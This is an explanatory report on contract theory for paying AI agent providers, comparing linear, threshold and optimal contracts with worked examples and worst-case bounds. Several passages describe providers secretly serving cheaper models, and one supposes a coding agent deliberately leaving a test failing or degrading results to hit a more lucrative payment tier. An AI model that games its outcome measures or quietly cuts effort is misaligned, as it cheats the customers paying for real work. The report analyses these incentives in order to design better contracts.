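# Simple versus complex contracts for AI agents, and what auditability is worth

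## What is a contract for an AI agent, and what makes one simple?

In economics, a contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets how much one party pays another for each outcome both can observe. Contract theory studies how to choose such rules when the paying party cannot watch the work. Its standard examples are salespeople and insured drivers. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their contributions to the field. Computer scientists took up the subject later, and some now apply it to AI agents, which are programs, mostly built on large language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision.

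Suppose a software firm pays a provider for an AI coding agent. The firm sends in a bug report and gets back a patch, but it does not see which model wrote the patch or how long that model spent reasoning. In economics, the firm is called the principal, the party that delegates a task and receives its result. The provider is the agent, the party that does the task, and its choice of model is a hidden action. The AI agent is a program the provider runs, not the agent in the economist's sense.

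Providers mostly charge by subscription or by the token, a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) explains that a fixed price per token lets a provider earn more by sending requests to a cheaper model, and that the customer will attribute a poor answer to the randomness of language models. Economists call this moral hazard: the agent is tempted to cut back on effort the principal can't see, because the principal bears the loss. The same problem affects billing. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the user sees only the finished text and cannot tell whether the provider has overstated its token count.

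Some evidence suggests that sellers give in to the temptation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested unofficial resellers that offer well-known models cheaply, or in countries where the official service is unavailable. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's "fingerprint", a statistical pattern in its answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These figures come from grey-market sellers and don't apply to official providers. A failed fingerprint check also doesn't prove that a seller substituted another model, though it makes this more likely.

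Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, describe a milder case at an official provider. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found that it had got worse at complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, traced this to two design changes. The model now decided how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a provider saving effort in a way that harmed its users. That interpretation seems a little hasty, because the changes also made answers faster and an effort setting with a default is hardly a hidden action.

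The firm can check only a little on its own. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, found just one method that a customer can run without the provider's help, a statistical comparison of the answers it receives with answers from a trusted copy of the model. A customer using a closed model has no such copy, so it can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. No version of the test verifies the bill.

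### The hidden-action model

The standard model dates from the 1970s and early 1980s. The agent has *n* possible actions, and action *i* costs it *cᵢ*. One action, which represents making no effort, always costs nothing. For a provider, the actions are the models it could run, and the cost is mostly computing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) defines each action as a pair, a model and a number of tokens to spend on the task. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their output, adds the options of serving a compressed version of the named model and switching models between requests.

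Each action leads to one of *m* possible outcomes. Action *i* produces outcome *j* with probability *qᵢⱼ*, and outcome *j* is worth *rⱼ* to the principal. The principal sees only the outcome, not the action. A strong model sometimes writes a bad patch and a weak one sometimes writes a good patch, so the outcome is only imperfect evidence of the action. In Saig and colleagues' version, the outcome is a score from an automatic evaluator, which may be a set of pass-or-fail software tests or another language model that grades the answer from 1 to 10.

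A contract is a list of payments *t₁*, …, *tₘ*, one for each outcome. No payment may be negative, so the agent never has to pay the principal. Without this rule, called limited liability, the model would be trivial. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, describe the arrangement it rules out, "selling the project to the agent". The agent pays a lump sum up front and keeps the full value of the result, so it has every reason to choose well, which in theory solves the incentive problem completely. In the coding case, the provider would have to buy the bug-ridden product from its own customer.

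The principal first announces the contract. The agent then chooses its best response, which is the action that maximizes its expected payment *Tᵢ* minus its cost *cᵢ*. If two actions tie, we assume the agent takes the one the principal prefers, since a tiny bonus would make the agent strictly prefer it. If *Rᵢ* is the expected value of the result, the principal's payoff is *Rᵢ* − *Tᵢ*. When the two parties' payoffs are added, the payment cancels, leaving welfare, *Rᵢ* − *cᵢ*. The contract therefore affects both the amount of welfare, through the agent's choice of action, and how it is divided.

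In this model, both parties care only about averages. That is a fair description of a provider that handles millions of requests, but less so of a small customer with one important job.

### Computing the optimal contract

The optimal contract is the one that gives the principal the highest expected payoff, however complicated its terms. When all the numbers are known, it can be found mechanically with a method due to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. For each action, the method finds the payments with the lowest expected total that would lead the agent to choose it. This is a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities and which computers solve quickly. The program chooses *m* payments to minimise the expected payment, with one inequality for each of the other *n* − 1 actions to ensure that the agent does no better by taking it. The program has no solution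 if a mixture of other actions produces the same spread of outcomes at lower cost, because no payments can then make the agent prefer the more costly action. After running all *n* programs, the principal subtracts each minimum expected payment from the expected value of the corresponding action and chooses the contract with the largest difference.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a small example that can be worked by hand. The explanatory labels in the first column were added for this report.

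| Action | Chance of a result worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 7 | Cost | Expected value | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (do nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (run the small model) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 (run the large model) | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The two parties can share at most 4, and only if the provider runs the large model. A natural first contract pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three results. The provider then nets 1 from the small model and 2/3 from the large one, so it runs the small model, and the principal's payoff is 4 − 2 = 2.

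Now let *a* be the payment for the result worth 1 and *b* the payment for the result worth 7. The provider prefers the large model when *a*/6 + 5*b*/6 − 2 is at least *a*/2 + *b*/2 − 1, which simplifies to *b* ≥ *a* + 3. The cheapest way to meet this condition is to pay nothing for the result worth 1 and 3 for the result worth 7. The expected payment is then 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, so the principal's payoff is 3.5 and the provider keeps 0.5 after costs. If the principal instead has the provider run the small model, it must pay at least 1 in expectation, so its payoff is at most 3. The optimal contract therefore pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise.

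A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the result. The provider nets 4α − 1 from the small model and 6α − 2 from the large one, so the small model becomes worth running at α = 1/4 and the large one overtakes it at α = 1/2. At α = 1/4 the principal keeps three quarters of 4, which is 3. At α = 1/2 the principal keeps half of 6, which is also 3. Any other share leaves the principal with less, so 3 is the most the principal can keep under a linear contract here.

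At α = 1/2 the payments are 0.5 and 3.5. The gap between them is exactly the required 3, but both are 0.5 higher than they need to be because a fixed share has to reward the mediocre result too. This accounts for the missing 0.5. The two best linear contracts give the principal the same payoff, but with a quarter share the provider ends up with nothing and welfare is 3, while with a half share the provider ends up with 1 and welfare is 4.

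### When the optimal contract pays less for more

A contract that pays 3 for the best result and nothing otherwise is simple. It is a threshold contract, which pays a fixed sum if the result passes a mark and nothing if it doesn't. The case against optimal contracts needs a larger example, and *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives one with four actions and six outcomes.

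| Value of the result | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance under action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chance under action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Chance under action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| Optimal payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

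The optimal contract gets the agent to take action 3. The expected value is 4.99 and the expected payment is 2.04, which leaves the principal with 2.95. But in the bottom row, a result worth 5 earns the agent 3.93, a slightly better one earns about half as much, and the best result earns nothing.

The principal does not want action 4, because it costs 0.2 more than action 3 and adds only 0.1 in expected value. A result of 5.2 can come only from action 4, and a result of 5.1 is more likely under action 4 than under action 3. The payments work as a statistical test of which action the agent took, and the value of the result matters only as evidence of that action. A supplier who delivers the best result on the list is therefore paid nothing, which would be hard to explain to them.

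It also invites manipulation. Dütting and colleagues describe a salesperson who hides or cancels orders to reach a total that pays more. A coding agent could leave one test failing for the same reason. Suppose the agent in the example can spoil a result slightly at no cost. Its best plan is to take action 4, which always gives at least 5, trim every result down to exactly 5, and collect 3.93 each time. The principal is left with 5 − 3.93 = 1.07. If the principal paid nothing, the agent would take action 1, which is free, and the principal would keep 2.01.

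Simple contracts vary widely in how well they perform in this example. To move the agent off action 1, a linear contract must pay it about 67% of the result, which leaves the principal 1.63. The best linear contract therefore pays the agent nothing and leaves the principal the same 2.01, about a third below the optimum. A threshold contract instead pays 2.2 for any result of 5 or more. If ties again go the principal's way, the agent takes action 4, always meets the threshold, and leaves the principal 2.89, which is 2% below the optimum. The agent also gains nothing by spoiling results. In this example, the optimal contract's odd shape adds very little over a simple threshold rule. Theorems are needed to establish how much a linear contract can lose in general.

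### Payment, reward and permission

People who write about AI agents use "contract" and "incentive scheme" for at least three different arrangements, and the model above fits them unequally.

The idea of a contract fits best when the payment goes to a provider, because the agent is then a company that has costs and profits and can turn the business down. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that Amazon's 2026 guidance on the economics of AI agents already recommends paying by outcome. For recruitment, that would mean one price per successful candidate screened and another per successful hire.

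Reward in training differs from payment under a contract. A developer gives a model a numerical score for its behaviour, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that an AI agent can be treated as if it maximised the user's payment minus its own costs. They grant that this rests partly on conflating the agent with its provider, whose goals may pass into the model by design or through training. They also note that how an AI agent responds to incentives depends on that training. The analogy between training and a contract is loose because training lacks three features that shape the contract problem. A training score can be negative, the model cannot decline the job, and the developer loses nothing by giving a high score, so there is no payment to subtract from the value of the result. Measuring the right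 thing is just as hard in training, but a theorem about the principal's payoff does not carry over without further argument.

A contract can also set what a running agent is permitted to do. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) uses "delegation contract" to cover the task, the authority granted to a coding agent, the package of work and evidence it must return, and the setting in which someone accepts or rejects that package. The authority part lists the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it may not take. This is a permission rule and involves no money. It narrows the list of actions available to the agent, whereas a payment scheme changes which action on the list is most attractive. A permission rule can therefore stop a forbidden command, which the system can recognise and block, but it can't prevent lazy reasoning, which nobody can see.

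One bug fix can involve all of these. The firm pays the provider for each fix it accepts, the provider has trained the model on a reward for passing tests, and a settings file on the firm's side keeps the agent out of the payroll code. (Smart contracts are something else again. They are programs, often on a blockchain, that carry out an agreement automatically, whether or not anyone chose its terms well.)

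### Three senses of "simple"

In the most obvious sense, a contract is simple if it contains few numbers. A linear contract has one, the share, and a threshold contract has two, the mark and the sum. By this count optimal contracts are often fairly simple, since Dütting and colleagues proved in the 2018 paper that when the agent has *n* possible actions, some optimal contract has at most *n* − 1 positive payments. A provider that can run any of three models, or do nothing, has four actions, so three positive payments are always enough. The six-outcome example also has four actions, and its strange contract uses all three payments.

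In a second sense, a contract is simple if the principal needs to know little to design it. Linear contracts have an advantage here because the agent's response to a share depends only on the expected value and cost of each action. In the three-action example, suppose the principal is wrong about the small model, and it actually produces a result worth 7 with probability 4/7 and a worthless one otherwise. Its expected value is still 4, so every linear contract performs as before and the best still yields 3. The contract that pays 3 for the top result is simple in the first sense, since it has only one positive payment, but designing it requires knowing how likely each action is to produce that result. Under this contract, the provider now nets 0.71 from the small model and 0.5 from the large one, so it switches to the small model and the principal's payoff drops from 3.5 to 2.29.

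The principal also doesn't know the costs it would need to choose the best share, because a provider's computing costs are private. Saig and colleagues therefore design contracts from an upper bound on the cost difference between models, which is easier to obtain than the costs themselves.

The third sense of simplicity is how easily an outsider can recompute the payment and get the same figure. Linear and optimal contracts hardly differ in the payment calculation itself, since a linear contract takes one multiplication and an optimal contract takes one table lookup. To confirm that the table's entries are right, however, the outsider must rerun the *n* linear programs on the same estimated probabilities. The computing is quick, but the estimates are open to dispute. Recomputation also requires the result being paid for to stay the same. If the score comes from a language model that grades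 the same patch 7 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, the payment will change even under a linear contract.

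## How much of the best payoff does a linear contract secure?

In the first example above, the principal's payoff is 3 under the best linear contract and 3.5 under the optimal contract. In the second, the payoffs are 2.01 and 2.95. The approximation ratio is the optimal contract's payoff divided by the best linear contract's, which is 1.17 in the first example and 1.47 in the second. A ratio of 1 would mean that the best linear contract is optimal.

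For any fraction of the optimal payoff, however small, there is a problem in which every linear contract secures less. Summaries of this field sometimes say that linear contracts secure "a constant fraction", but that is false without further conditions. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, by Dütting and colleagues, holds one feature of the problem fixed at a time, lets everything else vary, and proves how large the ratio of the optimal payoff to the best linear contract's payoff can get.

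| Feature held fixed | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of actions, *n* | *n* |
| Spread *H* between the highest and lowest expected value of an action | of order log *H* |
| Spread *C* between the highest and lowest cost of an action | of order log *C* |
| Number of outcomes, if there are three or more | no limit |

"Of order log *H*" means that the ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of *H*, so doubling *H* adds a fixed amount to the ratio. Any one of the first three rows is enough to limit the loss. A linear contract can do very badly only if the agent has many actions and both their expected values and their costs differ enormously. The "constant fraction" comes from these rows. With four actions, the ratio is at most 4 whatever the other numbers are, but this limit is constant only if the number of actions is fixed.

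### The upper envelope

The proof uses a graph with the share α on the horizontal axis, running from 0 to 1. For each action, the agent's payoff, α*Rᵢ* − *cᵢ*, is a straight line that starts at −*cᵢ* and has slope *Rᵢ*. At α = 1, the agent keeps the whole result, so the line's height is the action's welfare. The agent takes whichever action has the highest line, so its payoff follows the top edge of the set of lines, called the upper envelope. As the share rises, the agent moves to steeper lines, which represent actions with higher expected value and higher cost, and at α = 1 it takes the action with the highest welfare.

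In the three-action example, the lines cross at the two shares found earlier, 1/4 and 1/2. Between two switching points the agent's action stays the same, so a higher share only means the principal pays more for the same action. The principal therefore only needs to compare the switching points. Let α*ᵢ* be the share at which the agent switches to action *i*, with the actions on the envelope numbered from left to right. The first action is free, so α₁ = 0.

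The lines of two neighbouring actions cross at α*ᵢ* and then separate at the rate *Rᵢ* − *Rᵢ*₋₁, so at α = 1 the gap is (1 − α*ᵢ*)(*Rᵢ* − *Rᵢ*₋₁). This gap is the welfare gained by moving from one action to the next. It can't exceed (1 − α*ᵢ*)*Rᵢ*, the principal's payoff from offering the share α*ᵢ*, so each step along the envelope adds at most the best linear payoff to welfare. The first action adds *R*₁, which is also at most the best linear payoff because the principal gets it by paying nothing. If *N* actions appear on the envelope, the highest welfare is therefore at most *N* times the best linear payoff.

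The principal's payoff under the optimal contract can't exceed the highest welfare, because the payment must at least cover the agent's cost. So the ratio is at most *N*, which is never more than *n* and can be less. In the six-outcome example, the agent has four actions, but the ratio is at most 2 because action 4 never reaches the envelope and action 2 only touches it at a single point.

The bound in terms of *H* comes from sorting the actions into groups so that expected values within a group differ by less than a factor of 2. All the steps within one group together add at most twice the best linear payoff, so with *K* groups the ratio is at most 2*K*. If a provider has fifty settings whose expected values all lie between 1 and 3.9, there are only two groups and the ratio is at most 4. A similar argument for costs gives a factor of 4 per group.

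### A case where every linear contract does badly

To show that the ratio can approach *n*, Dütting and colleagues built a problem in which the principal does equally badly with every sensible share. Each action is worth 1/ε times as much as the one before, for some small number ε, and the costs rise almost as fast. Action *i* is worth *Rᵢ* = 1/ε^(*i*−1) and costs *cᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − *i* + ε(*i* − 1). With three actions and ε = 0.1, the numbers are as follows.

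| Action | Value of the result | Cost | Welfare | Share needed | Payment | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |

Each action always produces its own result, so the principal can tell from the result which action the agent took. The principal can keep 2.8 by paying 97.2 for a result worth 100 and nothing for any other result, while a linear contract leaves it at most 1.

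The missing 1.8 goes to the agent. A share of 97.2% would cover the cost of action 3, but at that share the agent would earn 1.62 from action 2 and nothing from action 3. The principal has to offer 99% for the agent to earn as much from action 3 as from action 2. As ε shrinks, the ratio approaches 3, and with *n* actions it approaches *n*.

Setting the share slightly too low also hurts the principal far more than setting it slightly too high. At 99.1% the principal's payoff falls to 0.9, but at 98.9% the agent switches to action 2 and the payoff falls to 0.11. Dütting and colleagues note in their 2026 introduction that this asymmetry holds for linear contracts generally, so a principal who is unsure of the best share should err on the high side.

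This loss comes from the contract's linearity, not its simplicity, since the optimal contract here is a threshold contract, which is about as simple as contracts get. A small change to the linear contract reduces the loss. The principal gets at least 1 whatever happens, so it could pay a share of only the value above 1. The switching points would stay the same, and the best payoff would rise from 1 to 1.99. But with more actions this payoff never reaches 2, while the optimal payoff keeps rising, so the loss still grows with *n*.

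Limiting the number of outcomes doesn't improve the guarantee for linear contracts either. Suppose every action leads to a result worth either 0 or 100, and the three actions reach 100 with probability 1%, 10% and 100%. The expected values are still 1, 10 and 100, so every linear contract performs as before. Now let action 3 produce, with probability 1%, a third result worth slightly more than 100. The optimal contract pays 9,720 for that result and nothing for the others, so the expected payment is 97.2 and the principal again keeps 2.8. The same construction works for any number of actions, so the ratio of the optimal payoff to the best linear payoff has no upper limit even with three outcomes.

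Adding one more action shows that a much larger family of contracts can also do badly. These are the monotone contracts, which never pay less for a better result. Suppose action 4 costs 100 and always produces a fourth result, slightly better than the third. The action creates almost no welfare, so the optimal contract pays nothing for its result. But a monotone contract that pays for the third result must pay at least as much for the fourth, and the agent would take action 4 to collect that payment every time. The best monotone contract leaves the principal about 1. Dütting and colleagues show that with *n* actions, monotone contracts can lose a factor of *n* − 1. Threshold contracts are monotone, so switching to them gives no general protection against this loss.

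This last result is correct, but the optimal contract is absurd. It pays 9,720 for a result worth about 100, because of a difference in value that the principal would barely notice. A principal who refused to sign it would fall short of the theoretical optimum but lose very little that anyone could obtain in practice.

### Agents that tolerate a small loss

In the bad case, an agent with a 97.2% share turns down action 3 because action 2 would earn it 1.62 more, a small sum on a job worth 100. If it chose action 3 anyway, the linear contract would leave the principal the full 2.8.

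Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020), in *The Complexity of Contracts*, turn this into a general condition. They measure money in units in which no action has an expected value above 1. A contract is then δ-incentive-compatible for an action if the agent gives up at most δ by choosing that action instead of its best one. In the example, δ is 0.0162. Their theorem says that for every δ above 0 and every γ between 0 and 1, some linear contract of this kind secures at least the fraction

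(1 − γ) / (⌈log₁₊δ(1/γ)⌉ + 1)

of the highest welfare, where the odd-looking brackets mean rounding up. The number of actions doesn't appear. The proof cuts the possible shares into bands, each reaching 1 + δ times as high as the last, and keeps only the most valuable action in each band. At the share where the agent is indifferent between the survivors of two neighbouring bands, the better survivor is within δ of the agent's best choice. The sum from the envelope argument then has one term per band instead of one per action.

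This guarantee is a true constant, but a weak one. With the most favourable γ, the formula guarantees about a sixteenth of the welfare when δ = 0.1 and about a 115th when δ = 0.01. The older bound of *n*, the agent's number of actions, is better unless *n* exceeds about 16 in the first case or 115 in the second.

The theorem is more useful in the setting it was written for, where an outcome is a set of items that the agent may or may not deliver. A coding task with 30 separate tests has over a billion such outcomes. In this setting, a good linear contract is easy to compute, but Dütting and colleagues prove that finding a fully incentive-compatible contract within any constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless P = NP.

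The agent may not tolerate the loss. As reasons it might, the paper cites evidence that people "gift" effort to their employers and the difficulty of working out which action pays best. Neither seems to describe well a provider that routes millions of requests automatically, since software can find a 1.6% saving and take it every time. An AI system that mostly follows the recommendations in its instructions might fit the assumption better. If the agent does always choose the action that pays it best, the principal can convert the contract into an ordinary one that guarantees a fraction 1 − √δ of the payoff, minus √δ − δ. In the bad case, where the principal would want this guarantee, the amount subtracted is larger than the whole payoff, so the principal is guaranteed nothing.

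### Uncertainty about the agent's cost

The second argument for a constant-factor guarantee assumes that the principal doesn't know the agent's cost. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022), each action takes a known number of units of effort, γ*ᵢ*, and the agent has a private cost *c* per unit. The principal knows only the distribution of *c*. For a provider, the effort could be the number of tokens and *c* the cost of computing one. The optimal scheme is a menu of contracts from which the agent picks, and the menu can be long.

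Linear contracts do well here because an agent that keeps half the result behaves like an agent with twice its unit cost that keeps everything. An agent with unit cost *c*/2 who keeps half the result compares the actions by *Rᵢ*/2 − γ*ᵢc*/2. This is half of *Rᵢ* − γ*ᵢc*, which an agent with unit cost *c* would use to compare them if it kept everything. The principal keeps the other half of the result.

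This is worth much only if the expensive agents account for enough of total welfare. The small-tail condition, where the "tail" is the cheap end, holds with threshold κ and fraction η if agents whose unit cost is at least κ account for at least the fraction η of total welfare. Let *c_q* be the unit cost below which the cheapest fraction *q* of agents fall. If the condition holds with threshold *c_q*/α and fraction η, a linear contract with share α secures at least (1 − α)η*q* of the highest welfare.

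Under the share α, every agent in the lowest-cost fraction *q* takes an action at least as valuable as the one an agent with unit cost *c_q*/α would take if paid the full reward. Each of them therefore leaves the principal at least 1 − α times the welfare of the agent with unit cost *c_q*/α. No agent with a higher unit cost than *c_q*/α has higher welfare.

For particular distributions the numbers get better:

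- If the density of unit costs starts at zero and never rises, at least half as many agents lie below *c*/2 as below *c*. A half share then secures at least a quarter of the highest welfare. Measured against the optimal payoff, which is a lower bar, the ratio for the best linear contract is at most 2.
- If the density never rises but the lowest cost is above zero, the ratio to welfare is at most 9, provided that agents with up to three times the lowest cost account for no more than a third of welfare.
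- If unit costs follow a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a standard deviation at least 1.77 times the mean of the original curve, the ratio to the optimal payoff is at most 3.

The linear contract is exactly optimal when unit costs are spread evenly from zero up to a level so high that the principal would not want the most expensive agents to work at all. Hiring an agent with cost *c* effectively costs the principal 2*c* per unit, because every cheaper agent could pass itself off as this one and must be paid enough not to. The principal would therefore like each agent to maximise *Rᵢ* − 2γ*ᵢc*. An agent with a half share maximises ½*Rᵢ* − γ*ᵢc*, which is half of that quantity, so it makes the choice the principal wants.

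A wide range of costs does not by itself guarantee that a linear contract does well. Suppose unit costs are spread evenly from 1 to 100, but the jobs are like action 3 in the bad case, worth 100 and costing the cheapest agent 97.2. An agent whose costs are 3% higher creates no welfare from such jobs. The only agents who matter are then nearly identical, and Alon and colleagues show that the ratio can again grow in proportion to *n*. In their model it gets no worse than that, however many types of agent there are. They warn against reading the constants too literally and consider the useful finding to be the contrast between a ratio that grows with the number of actions and one that doesn't.

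### When agents differ in more than cost

A customer is usually unsure of both a provider's unit cost and how likely its model is to succeed. In *Bayesian Agency*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) let each type of agent have its own costs and its own chances of each outcome. The guarantee then disappears, even if the agent's only choice is whether to work.

In a three-type version of their example, type 1 can produce a result worth 1/2 at a cost of 1/4, type 2 a result worth 1/4 at a cost of 3/16, and type 3 a result worth 1/8 at a cost of 7/64. The types occur in the proportions 1 to 4 to 16, so each contributes the same amount to total welfare. A contract with a separate price for each result pays every type exactly its cost and captures all three contributions. A linear contract must offer 7/8 of each result's value to get type 3 to work, which overpays the other two types, so it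 captures only 1.75 contributions. It always captures fewer than 2, however many types there are, so with 20 types the best contract's payoff is more than 10 times the linear contract's.

The advantage of complex contracts matters only if someone can find them. Castiglioni and colleagues also prove that with many types it is NP-hard to design any contract whose loss grows noticeably more slowly than the number of types. The linear contract's worst case is therefore about as good as that of any contract a computer can find quickly. Some individual problems, including this one, are still easy to solve.

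Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, study a milder version in which all types face the same list of costs and differ only in what their effort achieves. With *T* types, the worst-case ratio is then of order *n* log *T*. If costs differ too, their upper bound is of order *nT*. They also compare the linear contract with intermediate schemes. A principal who may use any menu but can't tell the types apart can fall short of one who can by the same order, *n* log *T*, so in the worst case the loss from not knowing the agent's type is of the same order as the loss from using only a linear contract.

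### From the worst case to AI delegation

A worst-case ratio describes the least favourable problem, not how common such problems are. The problem that produces the ratio *n* is contrived, since every action must be worth many times the one before and costs must use up nearly all of the value. The two examples that opened this section had three and four actions, and their ratios were only 1.17 and 1.47. Two examples can't establish what is typical, but they show that the ratio for an ordinary-looking problem can be far below the bound.

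There is more reason for optimism about AI work, because many tasks either succeed or fail. If a failed patch is worth nothing, paying a share of the value is the same as paying a fixed sum for success, and this contract is optimal however many models the provider could run. Guruganesh and colleagues show that even a menu of contracts for different types of agent can't improve on it. The condition that failure is worth nothing matters. Dütting and colleagues give an example with results worth 1 and 3, in which reaching 3 costs the agent 4/3. The optimal contract leaves the principal 5/3, while the best linear contract leaves 1. Paying a share of the improvement over 1 closes the gap.

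A provider that chooses both a model and a token budget has thousands of actions, so a bound that grows with the number of actions guarantees little. The 2026 introduction lists such vast and changing sets of actions among the open problems for AI agents. Guruganesh and colleagues found that the loss depends on the number of different gaps between neighbouring costs. If costs rise in equal steps, as they do when each action adds another thousand tokens at the same price, the ratio is only of order log *n*. The agent takes each earlier step at a lower share, so that step must add at least as much value as the present one. The *i*-th step therefore adds at most 1/*i* of the best linear payoff to welfare. For a thousand equal steps above doing nothing, the total is about 7.5, compared with a bound of 1,001 from counting actions. Costs don't rise in equal steps when budgets double each time or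 when the actions mix models with different prices, but the bounds based on the spread of values and costs still apply.

The agent's cost as a fraction of the value it creates is probably the most informative number. The slope of the upper envelope at any share α is the expected value of the action taken there, so the principal's payoff is 1 − α times that slope. Guruganesh and colleagues also use this identity for averages over types. If *L* is the best linear payoff, the slope can't exceed *L*/(1 − α) or *R*, the expected value the agent produces when it keeps everything. Integrating the slope from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the highest welfare is at most *L*(1 + ln(*R*/*L*)), however many actions or types there are.

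| Cost of the best action, as a share of its expected value | Ratio is at most |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 4.9 |
| 97.2% (the bad case) | 6.4 |

This explains why the bad cases all involve thin margins. Castiglioni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. If no result is worth more than 1, some linear contract always secures at least a twentieth of the optimal payoff, minus 0.002, and the principal can find it by trying only ten shares (1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on). A linear contract can therefore lose almost all of the optimal payoff only when that payoff is small.

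A bug fix worth $200 that takes $2 of computing falls in the top row, where the principal loses at most about 13% by using the best linear contract. This guarantee comes more from the large margin than from uncertainty about costs. If providers' unit costs were spread evenly between 1 and 3, and all providers created about the same welfare, the general bound of Alon and colleagues for densities that never rise would guarantee the principal only about a fifteenth of that welfare.

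Not every case falls in the top row, though. A provider that is short of computing capacity must count the business it turns away as a cost, which can far exceed its electricity bill. Long agent runs on low-value tasks, where the computing costs nearly as much as the result is worth, belong near the bottom of the table.

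## When is the simple contract also the best one?

The ratios above compare a linear contract with the optimal contract, which the principal can compute only if it knows every cost and probability. Sometimes the optimal contract is itself simple, so the principal loses nothing by using a simple contract. More often, the principal knows too little to compute the optimal contract, and a linear contract can be the best choice it has.

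### Two outcomes or two actions

A linear contract is optimal when a task can only succeed or fail and a failure is worth nothing. Lowering both payments by the same amount doesn't change which action the agent prefers, so the principal can lower them until one reaches zero. If only failure still earned a payment, the agent would switch only to actions that fail at least as often as the one it would choose unpaid, and the principal would be paying for worse results. So the principal should pay only for success. Dütting and colleagues give a longer proof in their 2018 paper.

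Proving a theorem fits this case well when a program accepts or rejects the proof. The argument no longer holds if some successes are clearly worth more than others.

Now let there be three results but only two actions.

| | Wrong patch | Correct patch | Correct patch that also fixes a second bug | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0 |
| Large model | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2 |

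If the principal wants the large model, it should pay only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the result's probability under the large model divided by its probability under the small one. This result best distinguishes the large model from the small one. The double fix has a ratio of 4, and the ordinary fix has a ratio of 1.33. The large model raises the chance of a double fix by 15 percentage points, so the payment must be 2/0.15 = 13.33 to cover the large model's extra cost of 2. The expected payment is 2.67. A contract that paid one flat amount for any correct patch would cost the principal 5.33 on average, twice as much.

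Like the single payment in the three-action example, this one depends on knowing the probabilities precisely. If the small model actually finds the second bug 10% of the time, the provider will run that model after all.

With more than two actions, a single payment for the best result is still optimal if better results are always stronger evidence of a costlier action and each costlier action creates more welfare. The six-outcome example meets the first condition but not the second, because welfare falls from 2.99 to 2.89 between actions 3 and 4. Lowering the cost of action 4 by just 0.15, from 2.2 to 2.05, would change the optimal contract to one that pays 8.20 for a result of 5.2 and nothing for any other.

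### Actions the principal doesn't know about

A provider can add a model, compress one or change a setting without telling its customers, so they rarely know every action it can take. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) assumes that the principal knows some of the agent's actions, including their costs and outcome probabilities, and that the agent may have any others as well. The principal doesn't know how likely the unknown actions are, so it judges each contract by its guarantee, the principal's lowest expected payoff across all sets of actions that include the known ones. Carroll proved that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear contract.

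Suppose the agent receives a third of the result, and the principal knows of an action that would earn the agent 400 after costs. The agent will choose a different action only if that also earns it at least 400 after costs, so its payment will be at least 400 whatever it does. The principal always receives twice the agent's payment, so it gets at least 800.

If the agent can earn *U* after costs from the known actions under the share α, the principal is guaranteed at least *U*(1 − α)/α. For a single known action with expected value *R* and cost *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*R*), which guarantees the principal (√*R* − √*c*)².

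In the three-action example, suppose the principal knows about the small and large models but can't rule out other actions.

| Contract | Payoff if there are no other actions | Guarantee if there may be others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for a result worth 7, otherwise nothing | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 25% share | 3 | 0 |
| 50% share | 3 | 1 |
| 57.7% share | 2.54 | 1.07 |

Under the contract in the top row, either model earns the provider 0.5 after costs. Suppose there were also a free shortcut that produced a result worth 7 slightly more than one time in six, and a worthless one otherwise. The provider would take it, because it would earn a little over 0.5, and the principal would keep about 0.67. The two linear contracts that tied earlier also have different guarantees. At 25% the provider earns nothing after costs, so it would switch to any free shortcut that earned it even slightly more.

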